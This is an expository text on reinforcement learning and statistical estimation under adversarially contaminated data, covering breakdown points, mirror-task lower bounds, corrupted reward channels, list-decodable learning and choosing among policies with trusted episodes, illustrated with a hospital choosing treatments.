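Even with unlimited records, the hospital choosing between a standard and a newer treatment faces a minimum loss of ε/(4(1−ε)) recoveries per patient under the Huber model. This floor is 1/36 when a tenth of the records are false, 1/12 at a quarter and 1/4 at one half. It stops rising there because a coin toss, which ignores the file, never loses more than 1/4 on average, so the file is worthless once half the records are false.

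### The breakdown point in statistics

Statisticians describe such limits with the breakdown point, the level of contamination at which an estimate can go to infinity. Frank Hampel introduced it in his 1968 doctoral thesis and presented it again, with a small change, in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971). He wanted to know how far to trust his method for approximating how an estimate reacts to slight contamination. His *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005) gives the rule of thumb that the approximation is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it.

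David Donoho and Peter Huber popularised a simpler version for finite samples in 1983. In their version, the breakdown point is k/n, where k is the smallest number of the n records that an adversary must alter to push the estimate arbitrarily far from its original value. For the mean it is 1/n, because one enormous record is enough. For the median of 11 numbers it is 6/11.

No estimator that shifts with the data can do much better than the median. For such an estimator, adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to the estimate. Take the six values 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3. An adversary can either add 1,000 to the last three or subtract 1,000 from the first three. The second corrupted sample is the first with every value lowered by 1,000, so the two estimates differ by exactly 1,000, and at least one of them is 500 or more from the original estimate. The adversary can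 make this error arbitrarily large by using a larger shift. Davies and Gather (2007) prove the general result in *The Breakdown Point*.

The condition that the estimate moves with the data is essential, since an estimator that always returns 7 never breaks down. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, discuss a less trivial case, in which only a third of the records carry any information about a slope. They cut off the ordinary least-squares estimate at −n and n, where n is the number of records. The result always stays between those limits, so its breakdown point is 1. Yet with 300 records, a single false one can move it from about 0 to 300. Hampel objected to this as a play with asymptotics.

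When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy's loss can't grow without limit, so by the formal definition no policy would ever break down. A more useful breakdown point is the contamination level at which the data stop constraining the answer at all.

### A task and its mirror image

Every task with rewards of 0 or 1 has a mirror task with the same states, actions and transitions, but with each reward r replaced by 1−r. If an adversary who controls half of the records fills them with data from the mirror task, the learner receives an even mixture of data from the two tasks. If the mirror task were the real one, the adversary could fill its half with data from the original, and the learner would receive the same mixture. Unlike the constructions for small ε, this one works no matter how different the two tasks are.

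A policy that earns V over H steps in the original earns H − V in the mirror task. Let M and m be the returns of the best and worst policies in the original. The best policy in the mirror task earns H − m, so the policy's two losses are

M − V and (H − m) − (H − V) = V − m.

For every policy, the losses in the two tasks add up to M − m, the difference between the best and the worst policy. Every learner therefore loses on average at least half that difference in one of the two tasks. If the hospital's newer treatment cures everyone or no one, M − m is 1/2, which gives the lower bound of 1/4.

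The loss can be larger with more actions. Suppose that one of 20 actions always gives a reward of 1 and the other 19 never give any. Once the adversary has mirrored half the records, every action appears to give a reward half the time, regardless of which one really does. A learner that chooses at random picks the right action one time in 20, so it loses 0.95 per step on average. No learner can do better than this in all 20 versions of the task, which differ only in which action gives the reward. A learner that always picks the same action loses 1 per step in 19 of them.

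The learner can therefore guarantee only what a random choice would earn. If it knows the value of some option without the file, as the hospital does for the standard treatment, it can also guarantee that value by choosing that option. A larger false share doesn't reduce either guarantee. A learner that may return a short list of policies can tolerate a false share of half or more, because it could return the best policy for each of the two tasks.

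### Simulating the mirror task online

The same attack works on a learner that is still collecting data. If two tasks have the same starting states, the adversary can toss a coin before each episode. On heads, it leaves the episode alone. On tails, it reports the rewards and next states that the other task would have produced in response to the learner's actions. Each episode is then equally likely to come from either task, whichever one is real.

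Exploration can't help when half or more of the data is contaminated. When contamination is light, an online learner can check a suspicious action by trying it more often, but at this level every extra trial has the same chance of giving a false result.

The number of tails varies by chance, but over 10,000 episodes an adversary allowed to falsify 51% of them stays within that limit about 98% of the time.

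This gives a larger loss than the online lower bound proved by Zhang and colleagues. At ε = 1/2, their theorem guarantees a loss of a quarter of the maximum return with probability 1/4, or 1/16 of the maximum on average. Their three-state task can be modified so that one action always leads to the good state and the other always leads to the bad one, with the two actions swapped in the second task. By contaminating slightly more than half of the episodes, the adversary can then force an average loss of nearly half the maximum return.

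The estimate for a single rarely chosen action can break down at a much lower level of contamination. In the earlier example with 100 treatments, suppose the best one cures everybody and 1% of patients receive it. The adversary then needs to change only half of those patients' recoveries to failures, which is 0.5% of all records.

### Spoiling one thinly covered pair

In a fixed dataset, let ν be the share of records from the least-covered state-action pair, and suppose the adversary can replace a share ε of all records. If it changes half of that pair's rewards, the data no longer show whether the action always gives a reward or never does. This takes ε = ν/2, or 2.5% of the data when there are 20 equally covered pairs.

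A theorem by Davies and Gather leads to the same figure. In regression, the breakdown point of any estimator that moves with the data is at most (1−Δ)/2, where Δ is the largest share of records that stay the same under some change of the unknown weights. In a table, changing the mean reward of one state-action pair leaves all the other pairs' records unchanged, so Δ is 1−ν and the limit is ν/2. Davies and Gather don't themselves apply the theorem to such tables.

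At ε = ν, or 5% with 20 pairs, the adversary can replace every record of the pair, which is worse for the learner than 2.5% contamination. If the data show a reward every time the action is taken, the action must really give one at least half the time under 2.5% contamination, but might never give one under 5%.

A Huber adversary can't overwrite genuine records, so it must add one false record of the pair for each genuine one. This requires a contaminated fraction of ε = ν/(1+ν), or about 4.8% with 20 pairs. If each pair has its own fixed share of false records, as in the work on contaminated bandits and Q-learning, no pair breaks down until half its records are false.

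Zhang and colleagues give two limits for fixed datasets, ε = ξ and d = 1/ε. In a table with even coverage, both correspond to ε = ν, the point at which the adversary can replace all the records of one pair.

With general features, the data can remain informative even when ε is well above ξ. In the earlier example of a cure rate proportional to the dose, ξ is 1% when every patient in the file received a tenth of the full dose. The cure rate in the file should be 10% if the full dose cures everyone and 0% if it cures no one. To make the rate 5% in both cases, the adversary has to falsify 5% of the outcomes, five times ξ.

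### Losing a pair and losing the policy

How much damage a contaminated state-action pair does depends on the task. Suppose a task has one state and 20 equally covered actions, only one of which gives a reward, and the adversary can change only rewards. By changing 5% of the records, it can erase every reward in the data. The learner can then only choose at random and loses 0.95 per step, the same loss as when half of all the data came from the mirror task.

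The same construction determines the minimum unavoidable loss almost exactly at lower contamination levels. If the one good action gives a reward with probability 20ε, the adversary can still erase every reward, and every learner loses at least 19ε per step in some version of the task. By the earlier argument about reward gaps, a learner that picks the action with the highest average reward never loses more than 20ε per step. The worst-case loss therefore rises almost linearly with ε and reaches the blind level at ε = 5%. The offline paper doesn't include this calculation.

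Now suppose the 20 pairs are ten equally common illnesses with two treatments each. The adversary can use its 5% to hide which treatment works for one illness, but this affects only a tenth of patients. A hospital that picks the treatment with the higher recorded cure rate loses at most 0.1 recoveries per patient on average. To hide the better treatment for all ten illnesses, the adversary needs half of the file. Both tasks have the same number of pairs and the same coverage, but in the first, the learner can take the best action at every step, so the whole return depends on finding it, while in the second, each patient's illness is random.

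An adversary who can falsify next states can cause the loss of much of a long task's value before any pair is spoiled. An example is the earlier machine, which earns 1 per step until it stops, now with 1,000 steps. Action b stops it with probability 0.1% at each step and earns 632 on average. Action a′ either never stops it and earns 1,000, or stops it with probability 1% at each step and earns 100 on average. If a′ has 5% of the records, the adversary can make these two cases look the same by changing 1% of those records, or 0.05% of the file. Wrongly choosing b then loses 368 on average, and wrongly choosing a′ loses 532.

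### Limits of particular algorithms

An algorithm can fail at a contamination level that another would survive. For example, the trimmed mean in Maity and Mitra's Q-learning fails at ε = 1/24. The guarantee for SEVER, the filter inside Filtered Policy Gradient, holds only while the fraction of false episodes is at most a constant c, which Zhang and colleagues call its "break point". They say that c doesn't depend on the data but don't give its value. The condition applies to each iteration separately, so an adversary who controls 1% of all episodes can exceed c in some iterations by concentrating its false episodes there.

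The limit for policies resembles an older one in statistics that applies only to some estimators. According to Hampel, Ricardo Maronna showed in 1976 that, in problems with many dimensions, a class of well-behaved estimators has a breakdown point of at most about 1 divided by the dimension. For 100 dimensions this is 1%, which resembles the condition that d must stay below 1/ε. Statisticians later built other estimators that reach a breakdown point of one half in the same problems, but no estimator can recover an action's value once an adversary has replaced every record of that action.

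### Rewards that are wrong in particular states

All these limits depend on how many records are false. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, instead study rewards that are wrong in particular states. In one of their examples, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. The robot gets the same false reading every time it returns to the shower, so repeated visits can't expose the error.

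Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C_s turns it into the observed reward C_s(R(s)). Regret is calculated from the true rewards up to time t, and an agent's worst-case regret is its largest regret over a class 𝓜 of possible tasks.

For their no-free-lunch theorem, the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and 𝓜 contains every true reward function and every corruption function. Then for every policy π, starting state s₀ and time t,

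Reg(𝓜, π, s₀, t) ≥ ½ max Reg(𝓜, π̌, s₀, t),

where the maximum is over all policies π̌. Even the best agent therefore has at least half the worst-case regret of the worst one.

The proof again uses the mirror task, which replaces R(s) with 1 − R(s) and C_s(x) with C_s(1−x) and so leaves every observed reward unchanged. An agent's true rewards in the two tasks add up to t, so its regrets add up to the difference in reward between the best and worst policies, as before. The robot can't tell whether the false reward is the shower's or the one for baking cakes.

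The ½ in this theorem is a share of the regret, not of the false data. The theorem puts no limit on corruption. If every observed reward is genuine in one task, then in its mirror task every observed reward other than ½ is false.

### What makes the true rewards learnable

Everitt and colleagues then assume that corruption is limited. The designers may have made some states safe, and at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. The task is also assumed to be easy, meaning that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that good states are common. Specifically, for every δ, at most a share δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ.

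Even so, two natural agents can fail almost completely. One maximises observed reward. The other is Bayesian, knows that some rewards may be false and maximises expected true reward. Suppose there are 100 risky states with observed rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and two of them are corrupt. Both agents may settle in the state that looks best when its true reward is 0.01, while the state that looks worst is really worth 1. They then lose 0.99 per step forever. (For the Bayesian agent, this requires a prior that leads it to prefer a single state, as almost all priors do.)

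Choosing less greedily helps a lot. A quantilising agent visits every state and then picks at random among those whose observed reward is above a threshold. With the best threshold and n states, its long-run loss per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/n))²,

which is 0.26 for two corrupt states in 100. The threshold there is about 0.86, so the agent chooses among 15 states, of which at most two are corrupt. This works only because good states are common. If a single state gave any reward, there would be no other good states to choose from.

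To remove the loss altogether, the agent needs decoupled feedback, which lets it learn about a state's reward while in a different state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it can observe a state's reward only from within that state, so if the observed reward is too high, the agent has no other source of information about it. With decoupled feedback, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen about the true reward of taking a shower.

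Everitt and colleagues assume that corruption depends on where the agent is, and not on which state it is learning about. They prove that the agent can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time if, for each state, at least one of two conditions holds:

- the agent can observe the state's reward from some safe state
- the agent can observe it from more than 2q states.

Under the second condition, at most q observations are wrong, so a majority vote gives the right answer. With ten corrupt states, 21 observers are enough, but 20 could split evenly. An agent that knows the true rewards can reduce its average loss per step to zero in the long run, and they prove that the Bayesian agent does so.

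The theorem shows that learning is possible, but its bound on the time needed is very large because the proof has the agent move at random. For ten states and two actions, with about five steps between any two states, the bound is about 20 million steps.

The agent could get decoupled feedback from careful human evaluations made in a laboratory, or from stories that describe many situations. Both can meet the theorem's conditions when the problem is a faulty sensor. They don't help if the evaluator makes the same mistake wherever the agent is, because all the observers are then wrong in the same way and voting can't correct the error. An agent that learns by watching a person act may also fall short, because the person's actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states. Everitt and colleagues construct a two-state example in which such an agent misreads the person's actions in one state,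 concludes that the person prefers that state and stays there forever.

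## Returning a list of policies instead of one

A hospital that may name two policies can be sure of including the right one even when half of its records are false. It names the best policy for each of the two mirror-image tasks. Computer scientists call this list-decodable learning, a term from coding theory, where the receiver of a badly garbled message lists every message the sender could have meant. Balcan, Blum and Vempala brought the idea to machine learning in 2008, for clustering.

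Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, applied the idea of returning a list of answers to a wide range of estimation problems in which most of the data may be false. Of the n records, a clean share α = 1−ε are independent draws from the genuine distribution. An adversary chooses the rest after seeing the genuine ones. A problem is (m, e) list-decodably solvable if an efficient algorithm can return at most m answers, at least one of which has an error of at most e.

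### How many answers a file can support

Suppose an analyst wants the average blood pressure of a group of patients, but only 2,000 of the 10,000 records are genuine, with readings around 120. The adversary invents four more clusters of 2,000 records each, with the same spread, around 100, 140, 160 and 180. Any of the five clusters could be the genuine one, so the analyst has to list five averages. The five clusters use up all 10,000 records, so there can't be a sixth of the same size. In general, at most 1/α separate clusters can each hold a share α of the records.

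Real clusters don't have sharp boundaries, so Charikar and colleagues count any cluster that holds at least a share (1−s)α of the records, for some s up to 1/2. Their Theorem 2.3 then guarantees a list of at most 1/((1−s)α) answers. With α = 0.2 and s = 0.1, the limit is still five answers.

If genuine records have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, the best mean on the list has an error of order σ√(log(2/α)/α), for a fixed s. At α = 0.2, this is 3.4σ with constants set to 1. This bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. With 10,000 measurements per patient, a typical genuine record can lie 100σ from the mean, so the best mean on the list is far more accurate than a single record, even one known to be genuine.

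The algorithm first gives every record its own estimate of the answer and requires all the estimates to fit inside one small ellipse. A false record can then affect the estimates for genuine records only by changing the shape of the ellipse. Each genuine record has about αn others like it, so an average of their estimates fits it almost as well as its own estimate does. The algorithm reduces the weight of records that no such average fits. It then groups nearby estimates and runs again within each group, halving the search radius every time. Finally, it picks centres whose surrounding balls don't overlap and each contain at least (1−s)αn estimates, which keeps the list short.

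A longer list doesn't necessarily allow a much smaller error. Suppose the genuine records follow a bell curve in 100 dimensions, and the learner knows only that its standard deviation is at most σ in every direction. For α = 0.2, Charikar and colleagues prove that if the learner returns up to 2⁹⁹ candidate means, even the closest is at least 0.25σ from the true mean with probability at least 1/2, however much data there is.

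### A few records that somebody has checked

A hospital can't tell from a list of policies which treatment to give the next patient. Charikar and colleagues therefore also define semi-verified learning, in which the learner has a small number of records verified as genuine in addition to the large untrusted file. In their example with α = 1/2, the false data differ from the genuine data only by a shift in the mean, and the learner could use a few verified records to identify the genuine half.

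The two models are closely related. A learner with m candidate answers should need only about log m verified records to choose between them. Conversely, if a method works with k verified records, a learner with none can draw groups of k records from the untrusted file and run the method on each group to get a list of answers. With α = 0.2 and k = 3, an average of one group in 125 contains only genuine records, so drawing about 375 groups gives a 95% chance of getting at least one such group.

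For some problems, the untrusted data narrow the possible parameters to a small ellipse, and a single verified record is then enough to find a good point inside it. This works when a record's loss depends on the parameters through a single linear prediction and the tails of the data meet some conditions. A factor of √d in the error bound then becomes 1/√α. For d = 10,000 and α = 0.2, that factor falls from 100 to 2.2.

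But so few verified records aren't always enough. In the example with 100 dimensions, a learner needs at least 43 verified records to have a 50% chance of an error below 0.25σ.

### Regression needs data that spread out

A learner that chooses actions must usually predict rewards from features, which is regression rather than mean estimation. Two 2019 papers, *List-Decodable Linear Regression* (Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari) and *List Decodable Learning via Sum of Squares* (Raghavendra and Yau), independently gave the first efficient list-decodable algorithms for linear regression. Both papers assume that in a share α of the records, the outcome is a fixed linear function of the features, up to small noise, and that an adversary chooses the features and outcomes of the rest.

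A list of every linear function that fits a share α of the records always includes the true function, but Karmalkar and colleagues prove that the adversary can make this list exponentially long in d. They get a short list by assuming that the genuine features are anti-concentrated, meaning that every hyperplane ⟨x,v⟩ = 0 with v ≠ 0 contains less than a share α of the genuine feature vectors x. Normally distributed features in d dimensions meet this condition because any particular hyperplane has probability zero.

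The reason is clearest when the file divides into separate groups, each containing at least a fraction α of the records and fitted exactly by one linear function. There are at most 1/α groups, so one contains at least a fraction α of the genuine records. The group's function and the true function agree on those records. If the two functions were different, all these records would lie on one hyperplane, which the condition rules out, so the group's function is the true one.

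Most files don't divide so neatly. For those, Karmalkar and colleagues take all sets of αn records that some linear function fits, and draw from them at random in a way that uses every record as evenly as possible. On average, a drawn set contains at least a share α of the genuine records, so enough draws will probably include a set that only the true function fits. If no hyperplane contains more than a share δ of the genuine features, with δ below α, a list of 20/(α−δ) functions contains the true one with probability at least 0.99. For α = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, that is 200 functions.

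They also prove that the condition can't be relaxed in general. Suppose each of d yes-or-no attributes is a fair coin toss, and half of the records are genuine. In the genuine half the outcome equals attribute i, and in the false half the adversary reports its opposite. The outcome is then a fair coin toss unrelated to any attribute, whichever attribute i is. Any of the d attributes could be the real one, and no single answer is close to two of them, so the list needs at least d answers. Attribute i is 0 in half of the genuine records, so a hyperplane contains exactly the share α that the condition forbids. (The formula printed for this special case makes every false outcome 0, which would reveal i. The general formula that follows it gives the right data.)

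Raghavendra and Yau also assume anti-concentration, but their guarantee allows a longer list than that of Karmalkar and colleagues, whose efficient algorithm returns on the order of 1/α answers. In Raghavendra and Yau's example, a quarter of the records are genuine, the true weights have length 1 and the noise is 10⁻⁷, and one answer on the list is within 0.01 of the true weights. Their bound on the length of the list doesn't grow with d, but it is about five billion here, with constants set to 1 and natural logarithms.

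Both algorithms are efficient only in a formal sense. For bell-curve features, the running time of Karmalkar and colleagues' algorithm is d/α raised to a power of order 1/α⁸, and 1/α⁸ is about 390,000 at α = 0.2. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* gives a reason to expect long running times. It proves a lower bound for algorithms that use the data only through estimated averages, and the power of d in that bound grows with 1/α, even for bell-curve features. *Efficient Certificates of Anti-Concentration Beyond Gaussians* (2024) extends the short lists to a wider class of features but also requires a very large amount of computation.

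### Why a table of states and actions fails the condition

There seems to be no published list-decodable guarantee for MDPs whose data are mostly false. *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the closest name but addresses a different problem. Each run of its algorithm returns one policy, and the goal is for repeated runs on fresh data to return the same few policies. In each state, the algorithm takes the lowest-numbered action whose estimated value is within a randomly chosen tolerance of the best. With high probability, the resulting policy is near-optimal and belongs to a fixed list of order SAH policies. The data come from a genuine simulator, so the list offers no protection against an adversary.

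The regression results don't carry over to tables. Each state-action pair in a table has its own feature, so if v is the direction that changes only one pair's reward, all records of the other pairs satisfy ⟨x,v⟩ = 0. With 20 equally covered pairs, those are 95% of the records, so anti-concentration requires more than 95% of the records to be genuine. Even with only two pairs, it requires more than half to be genuine, so it always fails at the contamination levels for which a learner needs a list.

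Charikar and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover tables either. It requires each record's loss to curve upward in every direction, but in a table, a record's loss depends only on the reward of the pair it records. Their ellipse result doesn't need this curvature, but for an evenly covered table with rewards of 0 or 1, a direct calculation with constants set to 1 gives an error bound of 2/√α. This bound is uninformative because the mean squared error can never exceed 1.

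These failures show only that the proofs don't apply. With a single state, a short list is easy to find, because a list with one policy for each action always contains the best policy, but this list can be much longer than 1/α. In the earlier task where one of 20 actions always gives a reward and half of the data come from the mirror task, all 20 actions look alike, so the list must include all 20 policies to guarantee the best one, although 1/α is only 2.

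### Exponentially many policies

With many states, the list becomes far too long to use. Suppose a hospital treats k equally common illnesses, each with two treatments, one that always works and one that never does. The illnesses are the start states of a one-step task, and there are 2^k possible patterns of which treatments work. The dataset covers all illnesses and treatments equally. Each record is corrupted with probability 1/2, and the adversary reverses the outcome in every corrupted record.

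Each treatment then appears to work half the time. All 2^k patterns produce the same data, so the learner has to return a list that is good for every pattern.

Consider any policy on the list and choose a pattern at random. For each illness, the policy is right with probability 1/2, independently of the others. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent quantities strays from its mean, the policy is right for at least three quarters of the illnesses with probability at most

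exp(−2k × (1/4)²) = exp(−k/8).

Any single policy is therefore this good for at most a fraction exp(−k/8) of the patterns, so a list that contains such a policy for each pattern must have at least exp(k/8) policies.

For 100 illnesses this is about 270,000 policies, and using the exact binomial probabilities raises the number to about 3.5 million. For 1,000 illnesses the number is more than 10⁵⁴. Policies that randomise don't help, because the same inequality bounds their expected return. Choosing the list at random doesn't help either, because a list half as long as exp(k/8) fails at least half the time for some pattern.

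A list of moderate length gains little over a coin toss, which cures half of the patients. The same calculation shows that a list of m policies can't guarantee a cure rate above

1/2 + √(ln m/(2k)).

With 1,000 policies and 100 illnesses, this limit is 69%. With 10,000 illnesses it is 52%.

Lists also do little to reduce the unavoidable error when less than half of the data is false. If a quarter of the records are false, the adversary can concentrate them on a third of the illnesses, where they match the genuine records in number. For those illnesses, the learner faces the same problem as before. Tossing a coin for them loses 1/6 of a recovery per patient on average, and with many illnesses a short list can't do much better.

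None of these calculations for policies is a published result, but *List Learning with Attribute Noise* (Cheraghchi, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2020) proves exponential lower bounds in a similar way. The paper studies ordinary classification with correct labels, where noise flips some of the attributes at unknown rates. In its construction, two attributes are noisy copies of each other, and the learner can't tell which is accurate. With many such pairs, there are exponentially many possible truths. Each hypothesis is accurate for only a few of them, so the list must be exponentially long. For functions such as the majority vote of half the attributes, its length is exponential in the number of attributes.

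### Records that connect the states

The limit of 1/α on the number of answers relies on each answer having its own group of records, as the five blood-pressure clusters do. But in the example with k illnesses, two patterns that differ for only one illness share nearly all their supporting records. Nothing in the file connects the right treatment for one illness with the right treatment for another, so the adversary's two versions of each illness combine into 2^k patterns.

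Longer records can supply this connection. Suppose each episode passes through k states in a fixed order, and each state has two actions, one that always gives a reward and one that never does. The data come from a policy that chooses actions at random, and the adversary may falsify a share ε of whole trajectories. Each trajectory shows one action and its reward in every state, which indicates the better action there, so the trajectory fits exactly one pattern of better actions across the k states. At most 1/α patterns can therefore each fit at least a share α of the trajectories. With half of the trajectories false, a list of two policies is enough for any k.

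This also works with noisy rewards of 0 or 1. Each step of a trajectory gets a score of 1 if the agent took action 1 and got a reward, or took action 2 and got none, and a score of 0 otherwise. Each trajectory becomes a vector of k scores, and the average score in a state is above one half exactly when action 1 is better there. If the rewards are independent, the score vector has a standard deviation of at most 1/2 in every direction. The mean-estimation theorem then gives a list of order 1/α candidates for the average vector, one of which has a total error E of order √(log(2/α)/α).

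In each state, a policy based on that vector loses at most twice the error in the state's score, so its average loss per step is at most 2E/√k. With α = 0.2, k = 10,000 and constants set to 1, this bound is about 0.034, even though four fifths of the trajectories are false. The loss per step shrinks as episodes get longer because the error bound applies to the whole vector, so the adversary can't make the error large in every state at once.

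The result assumes that every trajectory visits every state. In most tasks, the states an episode visits depend on the actions taken and are only a small fraction of all states. If each trajectory visits just one of k separate regions, the regions correspond to the illnesses, and the list can again grow exponentially with k.

Short lists could become possible again in the same way if contamination affects whole sources. Suppose 40 of 100 hospitals are honest, and each honest hospital has used both treatments for every illness often enough to know which works better. All 40 then report the same set of better treatments. At most two different sets can each be reported by 40 hospitals, so a list of two policies contains the right one. If each hospital treats only one illness, knowing which hospital supplied each answer doesn't help link the answers for different illnesses, and the list must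 again be exponentially long.

*Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) studies list-decodable regression with data in batches, which is close to this setting. A version for MDPs would also have to handle false next states and sources that cover different parts of the task.

### Choosing a policy with trusted episodes

A hospital with a short list can try each policy on patients whose outcomes it verifies itself. Suppose the list has five policies, returns lie between 0 and 1, and the hospital wants at least a 95% chance of choosing a policy whose expected return is within 0.1 of the best on the list.

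The hospital runs each policy for n trusted episodes and picks the one with the highest average return. Errors in the averages of two policies can add up, so each average has to be within 0.05 of its true value. By Hoeffding's inequality, an average misses by more than 0.05 with probability at most 2exp(−2n × 0.05²). For five policies to have a total failure probability of 0.05, this must be at most 0.01 for each, which requires

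n ≥ ln(200)/(2 × 0.05²) ≈ 1,060.

The hospital therefore needs about 5,300 trusted episodes in total. In general, choosing among m policies with tolerance τ and failure probability p takes 2ln(2m/p)/τ² episodes per policy. Doubling the list adds only about 140 episodes per policy at these settings, but halving the tolerance quadruples the number needed. The chosen policy can still be worse than the best possible policy by up to the list's error plus 0.1.

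The total here grows at least in proportion to m, not log m, because an episode run with one policy may provide no information about another. In a one-step task, the hospital can use the same trusted patients to test the whole list. It gives each patient one of the two treatments at random and counts the outcome, with double weight, for every policy that would have chosen the same treatment. About 4,200 patients are enough for five policies, and about 15,000 for 3.5 million policies. Sharing data this way is much harder over many steps. With two actions and 20 steps, random actions match a given policy's choices in only about one episode in a million.

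However, testing doesn't make the exponential list useful. With 100 illnesses, about 70 trusted patients are enough to reveal the right treatment for half the illnesses on average, because one outcome shows which treatment works for that illness. If the hospital guesses for the other half, it is right for about three quarters of all illnesses. It can do this without the list or the untrusted file, in which every outcome is a coin toss.
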